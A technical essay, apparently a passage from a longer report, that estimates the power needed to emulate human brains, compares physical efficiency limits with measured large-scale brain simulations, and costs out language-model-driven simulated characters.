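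*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that reading one bit from ordinary computer memory takes about 5 picojoules, or 5 × 10^-12 joules. At 8 bytes per synapse, each lookup takes 320 picojoules, while an operation on 2026 hardware takes about 1 picojoule. With 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving each second, the lookups alone would use between 3 and 320 kilowatts. At the low end of the range, memory traffic would probably use more electricity than arithmetic.

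An AI could reduce this energy use by running many copies of one person in step, so that each lookup served all of them, but the copies would need identical memories. It could also use chips that store each synapse's strength beside the circuit that uses it, as a brain does. The 1-kilowatt figure is therefore realistic for purpose-built hardware but optimistic for a rack of AI chips.

### How far conventional chips can improve

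*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the energy needed for one useful operation fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules in modern AI chips. This trend is known as Koomey's law, after researcher Jonathan Koomey. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

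AI chips have improved slightly faster than that recent average. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that their efficiency doubled every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives an improvement of roughly 40 percent a year. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) shows a steady rise over five generations of Google's chips, although it compares peak ratings rather than measurements on real workloads. Supercomputers for scientific work have improved more slowly. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best went from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years.

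Much of the latest improvement in AI chips comes from using fewer digits per number. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit. Power per chip rose from 1,000–1,400 watts to 1,800–2,300 watts. An emulation that needed 16-bit numbers would therefore gain almost nothing per joule from the new chip.

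Ho and colleagues estimated where the improvement will end for conventional chips, which work by charging and discharging tiny transistors and wires. One of the two kinds of loss they considered comes from switching transistors. Switching a transistor reliably takes at least 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, and one 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. The figure of 30 comes from the design of a simple 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch at a time. The figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits and other overhead.

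The other loss comes from the wires, which must charge up whenever a signal passes:

energy per operation = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

A wire's capacitance, the amount of charge it takes up per volt, has hardly improved in 15 years, so most of the remaining savings have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. Ho and colleagues allowed the voltage to fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Much below that range, transistors no longer switch off clearly enough for complex circuits to work.

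They drew random values from all these ranges many times and combined them. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4 bits, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits. That is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, chips would reach that level in the late 2030s.

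*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives a minimum much closer to what current chips use, about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation. At its peak 4-bit rate, Rubin already uses only 50 to 66 femtojoules per operation for the chip alone, so that minimum cannot be right at low precision. It may be a fair guide to what engineers can reach soon at 16 bits, where Rubin uses 450 femtojoules or more. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is better suited to the choices of an AI with decades or centuries to improve its hardware. Their estimate excludes several technologies that might use even less energy, including analogue circuits, light-based connections and chips that calculate inside their memory.

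### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit on erasing bits sets a much lower bound. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and this loss of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin), one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

An ordinary operation erases many bits because the circuit overwrites its intermediate results. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, a machine at the Landauer limit performs 3.5 × 10^17 operations per joule, about 350,000 times as many as 2026 hardware. The table converts each level of detail to watts using three efficiencies: 10^12 operations per joule for 2026 hardware with overhead, 2.9 × 10^14 for conventional chips at their estimated limit, and 3.5 × 10^17 for the Landauer limit. All figures are for one person simulated in real time. The figures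 for the two limits leave out cooling and other overhead.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | 2026 hardware | Limit of conventional chips | Landauer limit, 1,000 erasures per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance, or event-driven spiking network | 10^15 | 1 kilowatt | 3.4 watts | 3 milliwatts |
| Spiking network, every synapse at every step | 10^18 | 1 megawatt | 3.4 kilowatts | 3 watts |
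| Simplified human-scale simulation | 10^19 | 10 megawatts | 34 kilowatts | 30 watts |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10 gigawatts | 34 megawatts | 30 kilowatts |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 10 terawatts | 34 gigawatts | 30 megawatts |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 10^31 watts | 3 × 10^28 watts | 3 × 10^25 watts |

The values in the Landauer column are proportional to the number of erasures per operation. If each transistor switch erases one bit, the 30 to 3,000 switches that Ho and colleagues give for a 4-bit operation put the 10^15 entry between 0.09 and 9 milliwatts. A 16-bit operation needs about 16 times as many switches, which gives 1 to 140 milliwatts. Assuming 1,000 erasures is therefore mid-range for 4-bit arithmetic and optimistic for higher precision.

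Making bits reliable may raise the figures further. An energy barrier separates a stored bit's two states, and heat can knock the bit over it with a probability of about e^(-E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that probability is one half and the bit is useless. A barrier of 40 kT cuts the probability to about 4 × 10^-18, but is 58 times the Landauer minimum. If the machine lost the whole barrier energy as heat at every erasure, the spiking network in the table would need about 170 watts instead of 3.

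The minimum energy is proportional to temperature, so cooling the computer lowers it. On Earth this saves no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy pumping the heat back up to room temperature as the colder computer saved. A computer in deep space could radiate its heat into surroundings at about 3 kelvin and use about a hundredth of the energy, but its radiating surface would have to be enormous because cold surfaces radiate heat very slowly.

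### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing bits, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it, so the gate has erased information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run the step backwards. The leftover bits pile up, so the program copies its answer and then runs the calculation in reverse to clear them. This takes about twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory.

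The circuits also have to avoid wasting energy when they switch. A conventional chip connects each wire abruptly to the power supply and loses about half the energy it draws as heat, then loses the other half when the wire discharges. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and later returns most of the energy to the supply. The loss per step is roughly proportional to speed, so a circuit that switches 100 times more slowly loses about a hundredth as much, but doing the same work each second takes 100 times as many circuits. Slowing the circuits further stops saving energy once the transistors leak more in the extra time than the slower switching saves.

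An AI might accept this trade-off if energy were scarcer than matter. An emulated person would not notice running slowly if the simulated surroundings slowed down too.

Some erasure is probably unavoidable in an emulation. Different histories can leave a neuron in the same state after it fires and resets, so a program that could run backwards would have to store the differences forever. Sandberg used a result by Monteforte and Wolf, who found that networks of one simple neuron model lose about one bit per neuron per spike. For 10^11 neurons firing once a second, erasing 10^11 bits per second takes about 3 × 10^-10 watts at body temperature, ten million times less than the smallest entry in the table. Sandberg called this a very weak bound, and no known design comes near it.

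Practical reversible computing is still at an early stage. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because it would require substantially redesigning the chip, partly to keep signals from arriving at different times. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing built a test chip that recovered part of the energy its circuits used. Rubin and the other chips that run AI in 2026 still erase bits.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

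Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in 2022 that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the maximum energy efficiency of a conventional, bit-erasing machine of its size. If he is right, an emulation that did all the brain's work on such a machine could not use much less than a watt.

He started with the synapses, which by his count perform 10^14 to 10^15 simple multiplications per second, some with a precision of about 8 bits. A synapse multiplies by letting charged particles through a membrane, and random variation makes the result less precise. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many particles, so 8 bits takes about 100,000. At the brain's low voltages, each multiplication needs around 10^-15 joules, and all of them together need about 0.1 to 1 watt.

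Cannell then estimated the energy needed for communication. The brain contains about a million kilometres of nerve fibres. He assumed that carrying one bit takes about 10^-19 joules for every nanometre of wire, roughly the energy an electron gains when it moves through one volt. At 10 bits per second, the fibres need about another watt. The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, some of which keeps its cells alive.

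Measurements of the brain agree fairly well with this account. Sandberg cites about 10^-14 joules for one synaptic transmission, ten times Cannell's minimum for a multiplication. He also reports that neurons and glia use 38 percent of the brain's energy to maintain their resting voltages, while spikes use about 13 percent.

Critics attacked the physics of both estimates. One pointed out that a bit can have a high energy barrier without the machine losing all that energy when it erases the bit, so reliable computing can come much closer to the Landauer limit than Cannell allowed. Another thought his model of wires was unphysical. An Ethernet cable can carry 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres of copper with 2 to 5 watts at each end. This is 2 to 5 × 10^-21 joules per bit per nanometre, 20 to 50 times less than Cannell's figure. Cannell answered that his model correctly predicted the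 capacitance of real wires, and that his figure matched the wires on existing chips. The match is good evidence about wires that charge and discharge in the usual way, but it doesn't rule out more efficient designs.

Ho and colleagues give Cannell some independent support. They started from transistors instead of synapses, and their limit for conventional chips implies 3.4 watts for 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 0.2 watts at 4 bits. Cannell's conclusion therefore looks about right for conventional machines that do as much arithmetic as the brain, but it is much less convincing as a limit on all possible machines.

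Another critic thought the question hardly mattered. Even if an AI as capable as a person used a thousand times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, its electricity would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than many minimum wages. This is a good reply if the AI's work pays for its electricity. An AI that kept emulated people for their own sake would get no wages to offset that cost, so a thousandfold difference in power would matter more.

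Several people also objected that Cannell had measured how efficiently the brain performs its own operations, when the same tasks might need fewer operations. He partly agreed, saying that his claim applied to tasks that evolution selected for, such as vision, and that brains are very inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

### Copying a brain and doing its work

Sandberg's paper shows how much depends on that objection. His limit on the brain's erasures was higher than Carlsmith's only because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules for the Landauer limit at body temperature, when the correct value is 3.0 × 10^-21. The corrected total allows about 8 million erasures per synapse per second, assuming 10^11 neurons with about 8,000 synapses each.

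The Hodgkin-Huxley equations for ion channels take about 1.2 million FLOP/s for each compartment of a neuron. If a program treated every synapse as a compartment and erased seven bits per operation, it would use 20 watts, as much as the brain, even at the Landauer limit. With 1,000 erasures per operation, it would use about 3 kilowatts. However well engineered, a computer that erases bits could hardly run a simulation this detailed on less power than the brain uses.

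The simulation needs much less power if it can leave out the ion channels. Eugene Izhikevich estimated that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations take 1,200 operations per millisecond. His simpler neuron model takes only 13 and produces many of the same firing patterns. Sandberg thought special-purpose hardware could cut the power by another factor of 10 to 100.

An AI built from scratch does not need to simulate neurons. Sandberg gave the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer a few microseconds. The person uses billions of neurons to picture the items, compare them and move them one by one, while the computer handles the list directly. He concluded that the brain's energy use proves only that a system that efficient can exist. Other systems might do the same mental work with far more or far less energy, and he saw little reason to expect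 an AI's requirements to resemble those of an emulation. He thought emulating a brain makes sense if nobody can find another way to build an AI, or if someone wants a copy of a particular brain.

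## What brain simulations have consumed in practice

Researchers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, though not in real time. The best documented of these simulations would need roughly 300 megawatts to run in real time, about 300,000 times the 1 kilowatt calculated above for an event-driven spiking network on 2026 hardware.

Simulations run at different speeds, so a fair comparison has to include the slowdown, which is the number of seconds a machine computes for each second of brain time:

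joules per brain second = watts × slowdown

The result is also the power a real-time version would draw, provided that running faster wasted no extra energy.

### Human-scale networks of simple neurons

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which their team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran on 14,012 GPUs. *Nature Computational Science* published the work in 2024. The simulation uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with four types of synapse and updates them every millisecond. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when the average was 30.

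The machine's power has to be estimated from its parts. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists 3,503 computing nodes, each with four GPUs and one 32-core processor. At a typical 300 watts per GPU and 200 per processor, the machine draws about 5 megawatts before cooling. The simulation runs 65 times slower than real time, so each simulated second uses about 325 megajoules, equivalent to 325 megawatts in real time. At the highest firing rate, the equivalent is about 600 megawatts.

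This is far above 1 kilowatt for two reasons. The machine has a peak speed of 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so it could perform 8 × 10^18 operations in 65 seconds, about 8,000 times the 10^15 in the theoretical estimate. It also performs only about 2.5 × 10^10 operations per joule at its peak, a fortieth of the 2026 figure.

Most of the machine's computing capacity went unused. Each GPU can perform about 9 trillion operations per second, but the steps that added up incoming spikes ran at 2 to 3 billion. GPUs read memory efficiently in long consecutive blocks, but the data for a spike's targets are scattered. The team needed so many GPUs mainly for their memory.

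The network also has too few synapses. Its cortical neurons receive 1,000 inputs each, while real ones can receive 10,000. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that the network has about a tenth of the brain's synapses, and that running it used about a tenth of the computing speed of an exascale machine, which performs 10^18 operations per second. They conclude that today's largest machines are roughly big enough to model every synapse. They expect simulating learning and branching neurons to require much more computation, and think the neurons might eventually require more than the synapses.

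A smaller simulation gives some idea of how much power the missing synapses would need. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million simple neurons and 24 billion synapses. It ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 V100 chips. At 300 watts per chip, it used about 6 microjoules per synapse for each second of simulated brain activity, compared with about 7 for the Fudan run. Both power figures are estimates, but their agreement suggests that the number of synapses largely determines how much energy such networks use. Simulating a human brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in real time would take 0.6 to 7 gigawatts on similar hardware.

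Newer chips would reduce that. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 GPUs. At 1.7 kilowatts each, roughly what an H100 draws with its share of servers and cooling, they would draw 34 megawatts. Schons warns that the chips would still spend most of their time moving data, so even at that power the simulation would probably run slower than real time.

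The largest network that Golosio and colleagues simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Their paper gives figures for a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, only as an extrapolation. Some press reports gave the impression that a human-scale simulation had also run on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, and Futurism reported that a team had demonstrated one there.

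To study larger networks, the researchers had four GPUs each build their share of a much bigger network, as if the rest of the GPUs existed, and measured how much memory this took. The tests are good evidence that a cortex-sized network would fit in JUPITER's memory, but because no neurons fired, they don't show how fast it would run or how much energy it would use.

Other machines have run networks of that size. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, reports simulating 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses on its Fugaku supercomputer in 2022. The 2026 simulation by Feng and colleagues had about twice as many synapses as the Fudan network.

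### How much of a person the Fudan model captured

The Fudan network took its layout from brain scans of Jianfeng Feng, the team's senior author, which divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across. A cube of cortex contains about 834,000 model neurons, and the program drew the synapse strengths for each type of neuron in a cube from a shared statistical distribution. The model therefore has the rough proportions and main pathways of his brain, but not his individual synapses.

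Lu and colleagues tuned these distributions until the model's simulated blood-oxygen signal matched the signal from a real scanner. The correlation reached 0.93 for a resting brain. In another test, one of the researchers looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. Instead of giving the model the pictures, the team adjusted its visual input region to match the researcher's scan and let the activity spread from there.

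The correlation with the real brain then averaged 0.53. The team also trained a statistical model on the subject's real brain activity and used it to predict the subject's ratings from the simulated activity. The predictions correlated at 0.575 with the actual ratings. This is fair evidence that activity spreads through the simulation along roughly the right routes, but much weaker evidence that the simulation reproduces how the subject judges pictures, because the recorded activity fed into it already contained information about each picture.

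The team tuned the simulation to match the scanner using a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each. Larger networks built with the same settings gave very similar signals, so the match did not depend on having 86 billion neurons. An AI that accepted a matching brain scan as its standard for a human could therefore use a network 430 times smaller.

The model can't learn, and it leaves out the delays between neurons and many kinds of ion channel. According to Schons, the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time. No model, including this one, has reproduced a particular person's speech, memories or decisions. A May 2026 article by the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, put human brain emulation a few decades away.

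### A detailed mouse cortex, scaled up to a human

In 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced one of the largest detailed brain simulations, a model of the whole mouse cortex with 86 regions, about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They ran it on Fugaku, which has 158,976 nodes and performs 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that each simulated neuron consists of hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds. Even much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

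The level of detail is roughly electrophysiology, with one simplification. The developers of Neulite, the program that simulated the neurons, describe the neuron model as "perisomatic", which means that the cell body has the active ion channels and the branches only conduct current passively.

Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts when it runs the standard supercomputer benchmark. Assuming that it drew the same power here, scaling the run up to a human brain takes three steps:

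1. 30 megawatts × 32 = 960 megawatts for a mouse cortex in real time.
2. 86 billion human neurons ÷ 9 million mouse neurons = about 9,600.
3. 960 megawatts × 9,600 = about 9.2 terawatts for a human brain in real time.

That is nearly half of humanity's average power use, and about 900 times the 10 gigawatts calculated earlier for an electrophysiology model on 2026 hardware. Fugaku's low efficiency, about 1.5 × 10^10 operations per joule, accounts for a factor of roughly 70 in that difference. Assuming Fugaku ran at its peak speed, the run implies that simulating a human brain would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, 14 times Sandberg and Bostrom's figure.

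Scaling by neuron count introduces a large error because neurons differ in size and number of synapses. Around 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few synapses. Counting only the 21 billion neurons that GeekWire gives for the human cortex lowers the estimate to 2.2 terawatts. Scaling by synapses, of which the human brain has 10^14 to 10^15, gives 3.7 to 37 terawatts. Estimates based on the same run therefore differ by up to a factor of 17.

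The calculation also assumes that a larger machine uses no more energy per neuron than a smaller one. In tests by Lu and colleagues, simulations took longer as the team added GPUs, even though each GPU simulated the same number of neurons, because more spikes had to travel between chips. The estimate of 9.2 terawatts could therefore be too low for conventional machines.

Arkhipov thought a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. He added that running a model does not make it complete or accurate. The simulated mouse cortex has no plasticity, so its connections never change with experience. It also lacks neuromodulators and has only crude sensory input.

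### Fruit flies

Simulating a fruit fly's brain takes so little computing power that electricity is hardly a constraint. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model with the wiring of all 140,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses in a fly's brain. Schons estimates that a simple model neuron takes 1 to 10 million operations per second. At that rate the whole fly brain takes at most 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which a gaming computer can supply and the best 2026 hardware could deliver for about 1.4 watts. Scaling up by neuron count gives 90 to 900 kilowatts for a human brain.

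The researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread through the network. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model reproduced one act of feeding and one of grooming, but it didn't fly, court or learn. The researchers also kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it would not interfere with the feeding response.

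More computing power would not supply the missing behaviour, because the wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how quickly each one recovers after firing or how strong each synapse is. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers very rarely have both the wiring and the recorded activity of the same animal. Without both, the power needed to run a fly model is only a rough guide to what a faithful emulation would need.

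### Energy per synaptic event

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Energy per event allows for differences in network size, speed and firing rate. The Fudan network had about 3.3 × 10^14 events per brain second at its lowest firing rate, so it used roughly 1 microjoule per event. At the highest rate this fell to about 0.4 microjoules, because the machine uses a lot of energy even when few neurons fire.

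Direct measurements of smaller networks give similar or higher numbers. In 2018 Sacha van Albada and colleagues ran a model of a small patch of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses, on both an ordinary computer cluster and SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine from the University of Manchester. Both used about 6 microjoules per event. SpiNNaker was designed to run in real time with 1-millisecond steps, but it needed shorter steps to match the cluster's accuracy and ran 20 times slower than real time.

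Chips with more specialised circuits use far less energy. IBM's TrueNorth, a 2014 chip with a million neurons and 256 million synapses, used about 26 picojoules per event, some 200,000 times less than SpiNNaker in that comparison. If a brain has 10^13 to 10^15 events per second, simulating it at that efficiency would take between 260 watts and 26 kilowatts. This estimate is for a very crude network, because TrueNorth's neurons have only 256 inputs each and its synapses cannot learn. Still, it shows that the hundreds of megawatts in the Fudan run come largely from running a spiking network on unsuitable hardware. According to the figure Sandberg cites, a real synapse uses about 10^-14 joules per transmission, 2,600 times less than TrueNorth uses per event.

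Neuromorphic machines still hold far fewer neurons than a human brain. Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* that the German company Sparxity has installed a 656,640-core system based on the successor to SpiNNaker. At about 1,000 simple neurons per core, it could hold some 650 million neurons, less than 1 percent of the number in a human brain. Sparxity claims large energy savings for machine learning.

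### Where the 2.7-gigawatt figure comes from

*A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) gives a widely repeated estimate that simulating a human brain would take about 2.7 gigawatts. The estimate is based on the Blue Brain Project, a now-closed Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail.

One of its simulations covered 10 million cortical neurons and drew about 270 kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan multiplied this by 10 to get 2.7 megawatts for a mouse brain of 100 million neurons, and by another 1,000 to get 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain of 100 billion.

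The Blue Brain computer needed more than 8 hours, or 28,800 seconds, to simulate one second of brain activity. A machine 10,000 times larger would draw 2.7 gigawatts and still need more than 8 hours for each second. Running the same method in real time would take about 78 terawatts.

Stiefel and Coggan correct for the slowdown later in their paper, but they use a factor of 3 × 10^5, when 8 hours is about 3 × 10^4 seconds. They also say that, before this correction, the brain is 9 × 10^8 times more efficient than the simulation, but dividing 2.7 gigawatts by their 12 watts for a brain gives 2.25 × 10^8. Together, the two errors overstate the power needed to run the simulation in real time by a factor of about 42.

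The table compares the main runs. The last column uses neuron count to scale each run to a human brain simulated in real time, so it has the errors described above. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Machine and power | Seconds per brain second | Scaled to one human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale network, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Spiking network | 14,012 GPUs, about 5 MW (estimate) | 65 to 119 | 0.3 to 0.6 GW |
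| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Spiking network | 32 V100 GPUs, about 10 kW (estimate, chips only) | 15 | 3 GW |
| Mouse cortex, Allen Institute and partners | 9 million | 26 billion | Electrophysiology, simplified branches | Fugaku, about 30 MW | up to 32 | 9 TW |
| Cortical circuit, Blue Brain Project | 10 million | – | Electrophysiology, with some molecular detail | Blue Brain supercomputer, 270 kW | over 28,800 | 78 TW (for 10^11 neurons) |

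The Fugaku run used about a seventh as much energy per neuron as the Blue Brain run. The two models differ in their details, so better software and hardware may explain only part of the improvement.

### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan used the Blue Brain figures to argue that nobody can build a superintelligence with present-day chips. They assume that matching human intelligence takes as much computation as the brain performs, with no shortcuts, and that a detailed brain simulation is a fair measure of what this costs on a computer. They then multiply four numbers:

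power = brain's power × relative inefficiency of computers × number of people to outdo × margin of superiority

The calculation uses 8 million people, on the assumption that 1 percent of humanity spends a tenth of its time planning and coordinating society. The margin is 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. The total is 7.8 × 10^22 watts, tens of billions of times the 1.2 terawatts that US power stations could generate in 2022. In a more optimistic version, the AI has to outdo only one person and runs a thousand times more efficiently than the simulation, but it still needs about 10 terawatts.

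Correcting the two errors lowers the main estimate to about 2 × 10^21 watts, which is still impossible to supply, and the optimistic estimate to about 230 gigawatts, a fifth of US generating capacity. Under the paper's own assumptions, the optimistic estimate therefore no longer rules out a superintelligence.

The figures also depend on the computer's energy efficiency. Blue Brain's computer performed about 5 × 10^9 operations per joule, and AI hardware in 2026 performs nearly 200 times as many, although at lower precision. If that precision were enough, the estimate for one simulated brain would fall from 78 terawatts to about 0.4.

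A bigger problem is the assumption that intelligence requires as much computation as a detailed simulation. The Blue Brain program mostly calculates what cells do physically. A system that only has to match the brain's performance can probably skip much of that, which is why Carlsmith's estimate is so far below the figures for detailed emulations.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that an AI need not copy the brain's structure, but said it must do as much computation. They argued that a single neuron does complex work, that simple point neurons will certainly not be enough, and that even the Blue Brain model omits much of what happens inside a cell. They therefore believed the true cost was higher than their estimate.

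They may be right that point neurons are too simple, but the research on dendrites described earlier suggests that a network imitating every neuron's firing needs at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. On 2026 hardware that takes 1 gigawatt, 78,000 times less than their method implies. Their argument depends on intelligence requiring the rest of the simulated chemistry, but they give no evidence that it does. They also don't count success at particular tasks, such as writing text, as evidence of intelligence equal to a human's, so it is hard for any existing AI to count against their premise, even though AI systems already do a wide range of intellectual work without simulating ion channels.

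*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the estimate more narrowly, as the cost of mimicking a human brain, which is a better use of it. Scaled up, the Blue Brain run would need about 65 times as much power as all US power stations can generate, and the Fugaku run about 8 times as much. An AI that only accepted people simulated down to their ion channels could not run even one of them in real time with those programs and machines on the whole US electricity supply.

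## Simplified simulated people

An AI that only wanted something that talked and acted like a person could use a simulated character, such as a persona played by a language model, without modeling neurons. At human speed, such a character needs about 2 watts on recent hardware, 1/500 of the kilowatt calculated earlier for the lowest-power emulation. The character may or may not qualify as human under a preference for flourishing humans, and an AI with that preference can save this power only if it does.

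### The power a talking character needs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer combines the text so far with billions of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. To play a character, the model takes in a description of the person and of recent events, and generates what that person might say, think or do next.

People talk at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 3 tokens a second. Suppose a character produces tokens at that rate for 16 waking hours and then stops for 8:

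3 tokens per second × 57,600 seconds = 172,800 tokens per day

At 1 joule per token, 172,800 tokens a day use 172,800 joules, an average of 2 watts. This allowance is generous, because people say only about 16,000 words a day, which takes about an eighth of the tokens. The rest can be used for silent thoughts and descriptions of actions.

Most of the saving comes from not simulating neurons. A language model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 32 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s to talk at human speed. That is a five-thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, though that estimate also covers vision, movement and everything else the brain does.

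Measured energy use is often below 1 joule per token. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 models on NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 chips. Qwen 3 32B, a model of the size in the example above, used 0.15 joules per token in ordinary conversation. At that rate, the example would use 0.3 watts on average. This counts only the chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* explains that such figures are not interchangeable with those that include power delivery and cooling. Chung and colleagues put the chips' share of a data centre's power at 50 to 70 percent, so the full figure is 0.4 to 0.6 watts.

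Larger models generally use more energy per token. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.37 joules per token for a model with 120 billion weights, using a formula in which energy rises in proportion to size. Some designs use less energy than that formula predicts. Qwen 3 235B uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token, and it needed about 0.4 joules per token in tests by Chung and colleagues.

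*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, gives a much higher estimate. They simulated large-scale use of models with over 200 billion weights. A typical reply of 300 tokens took 0.31 watt-hours, or 3.7 joules per token, which would put a character at about 7 watts. They counted the whole server and its cooling, assumed the older H100 chips, and included one model that uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. They expected improvements already close to deployment to cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20, which would bring the character below 1 watt.

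The model is trained only once, so training doesn't count as upkeep. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message includes a share of the energy used in development, so it is too high as a measure of upkeep.

### One model, many characters

A chip uses a lot of energy to fetch a model's weights from memory, but it can then use them for hundreds of simulated characters at once. Without this sharing, even a small model uses a lot of energy per token. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) measured 4.9 joules per token for Mistral 7B serving one user at a time on an A100, an older chip. Qwen 3 32B has more than four times as many weights, but it used about 32 times less energy per token on a newer chip running 512 conversations together.

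The difference in chips explains some of that gap, but Chkir and colleagues also measured the effect of sharing directly. Running up to eight requests together cut the energy per token by up to 87 percent, close to the 87.5 percent that would be saved if eight requests used no more energy than one.

Unlike uploads, characters can share hardware this way even if their memories differ. A few pages of text can be all that distinguishes one character from another, so thousands of different characters can use the same weights.

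### Hidden reasoning and long memory

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, usually without showing it to the user. In measurements by Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B averaged 627 tokens per reply in conversation and 7,035 when it reasoned through graduate-level science questions. The longer replies also filled the chip's memory, so it could generate only 128 at once and each token used twice the energy. As a result, each science answer took 2,192 joules, compared with 95 for a conversational reply. A character that reasoned that much before everything it said would use about 7 watts instead of 0.3, counting only the chips, although small talk should need far less reasoning than science questions.

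A long memory takes a lot of energy because the model stores a set of numbers for every token in its working text and has to read all of them to produce the next token. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for this energy use and fitted it to measurements from 13 models, with an average error of 12 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, an additional token takes 0.20 joules when the working text is 5,000 tokens long and 2.35 joules when it is 68,000. Keeping the stored numbers between replies avoids processing the text again, but the model still has to read them.

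At 3 tokens a second, a character would fill 68,000 tokens with its own words in a little over six hours. By the same formula, keeping a complete record of one waking day in its working text would raise the energy to about 6 joules per token, or 12 watts on average. A complete record of a year would take over 2,000 joules per token and about 8 terabytes of fast memory. The character would then draw more than 4 kilowatts, several times as much as an event-driven emulation. The formula may not hold so far outside the measured range, but it shows why a long-lived character could not keep its whole past in its working text.

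*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a cheaper arrangement, tested with 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character had a diary stored as ordinary text. When something happened, the program looked up the few entries that seemed relevant and gave only those to the model. It also periodically generated general conclusions from recent entries and added them to the diary. This keeps the model's input short, but the character can't use entries that the search misses.

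The table shows how these conditions affect a character that speaks 3 tokens a second for 16 hours a day.

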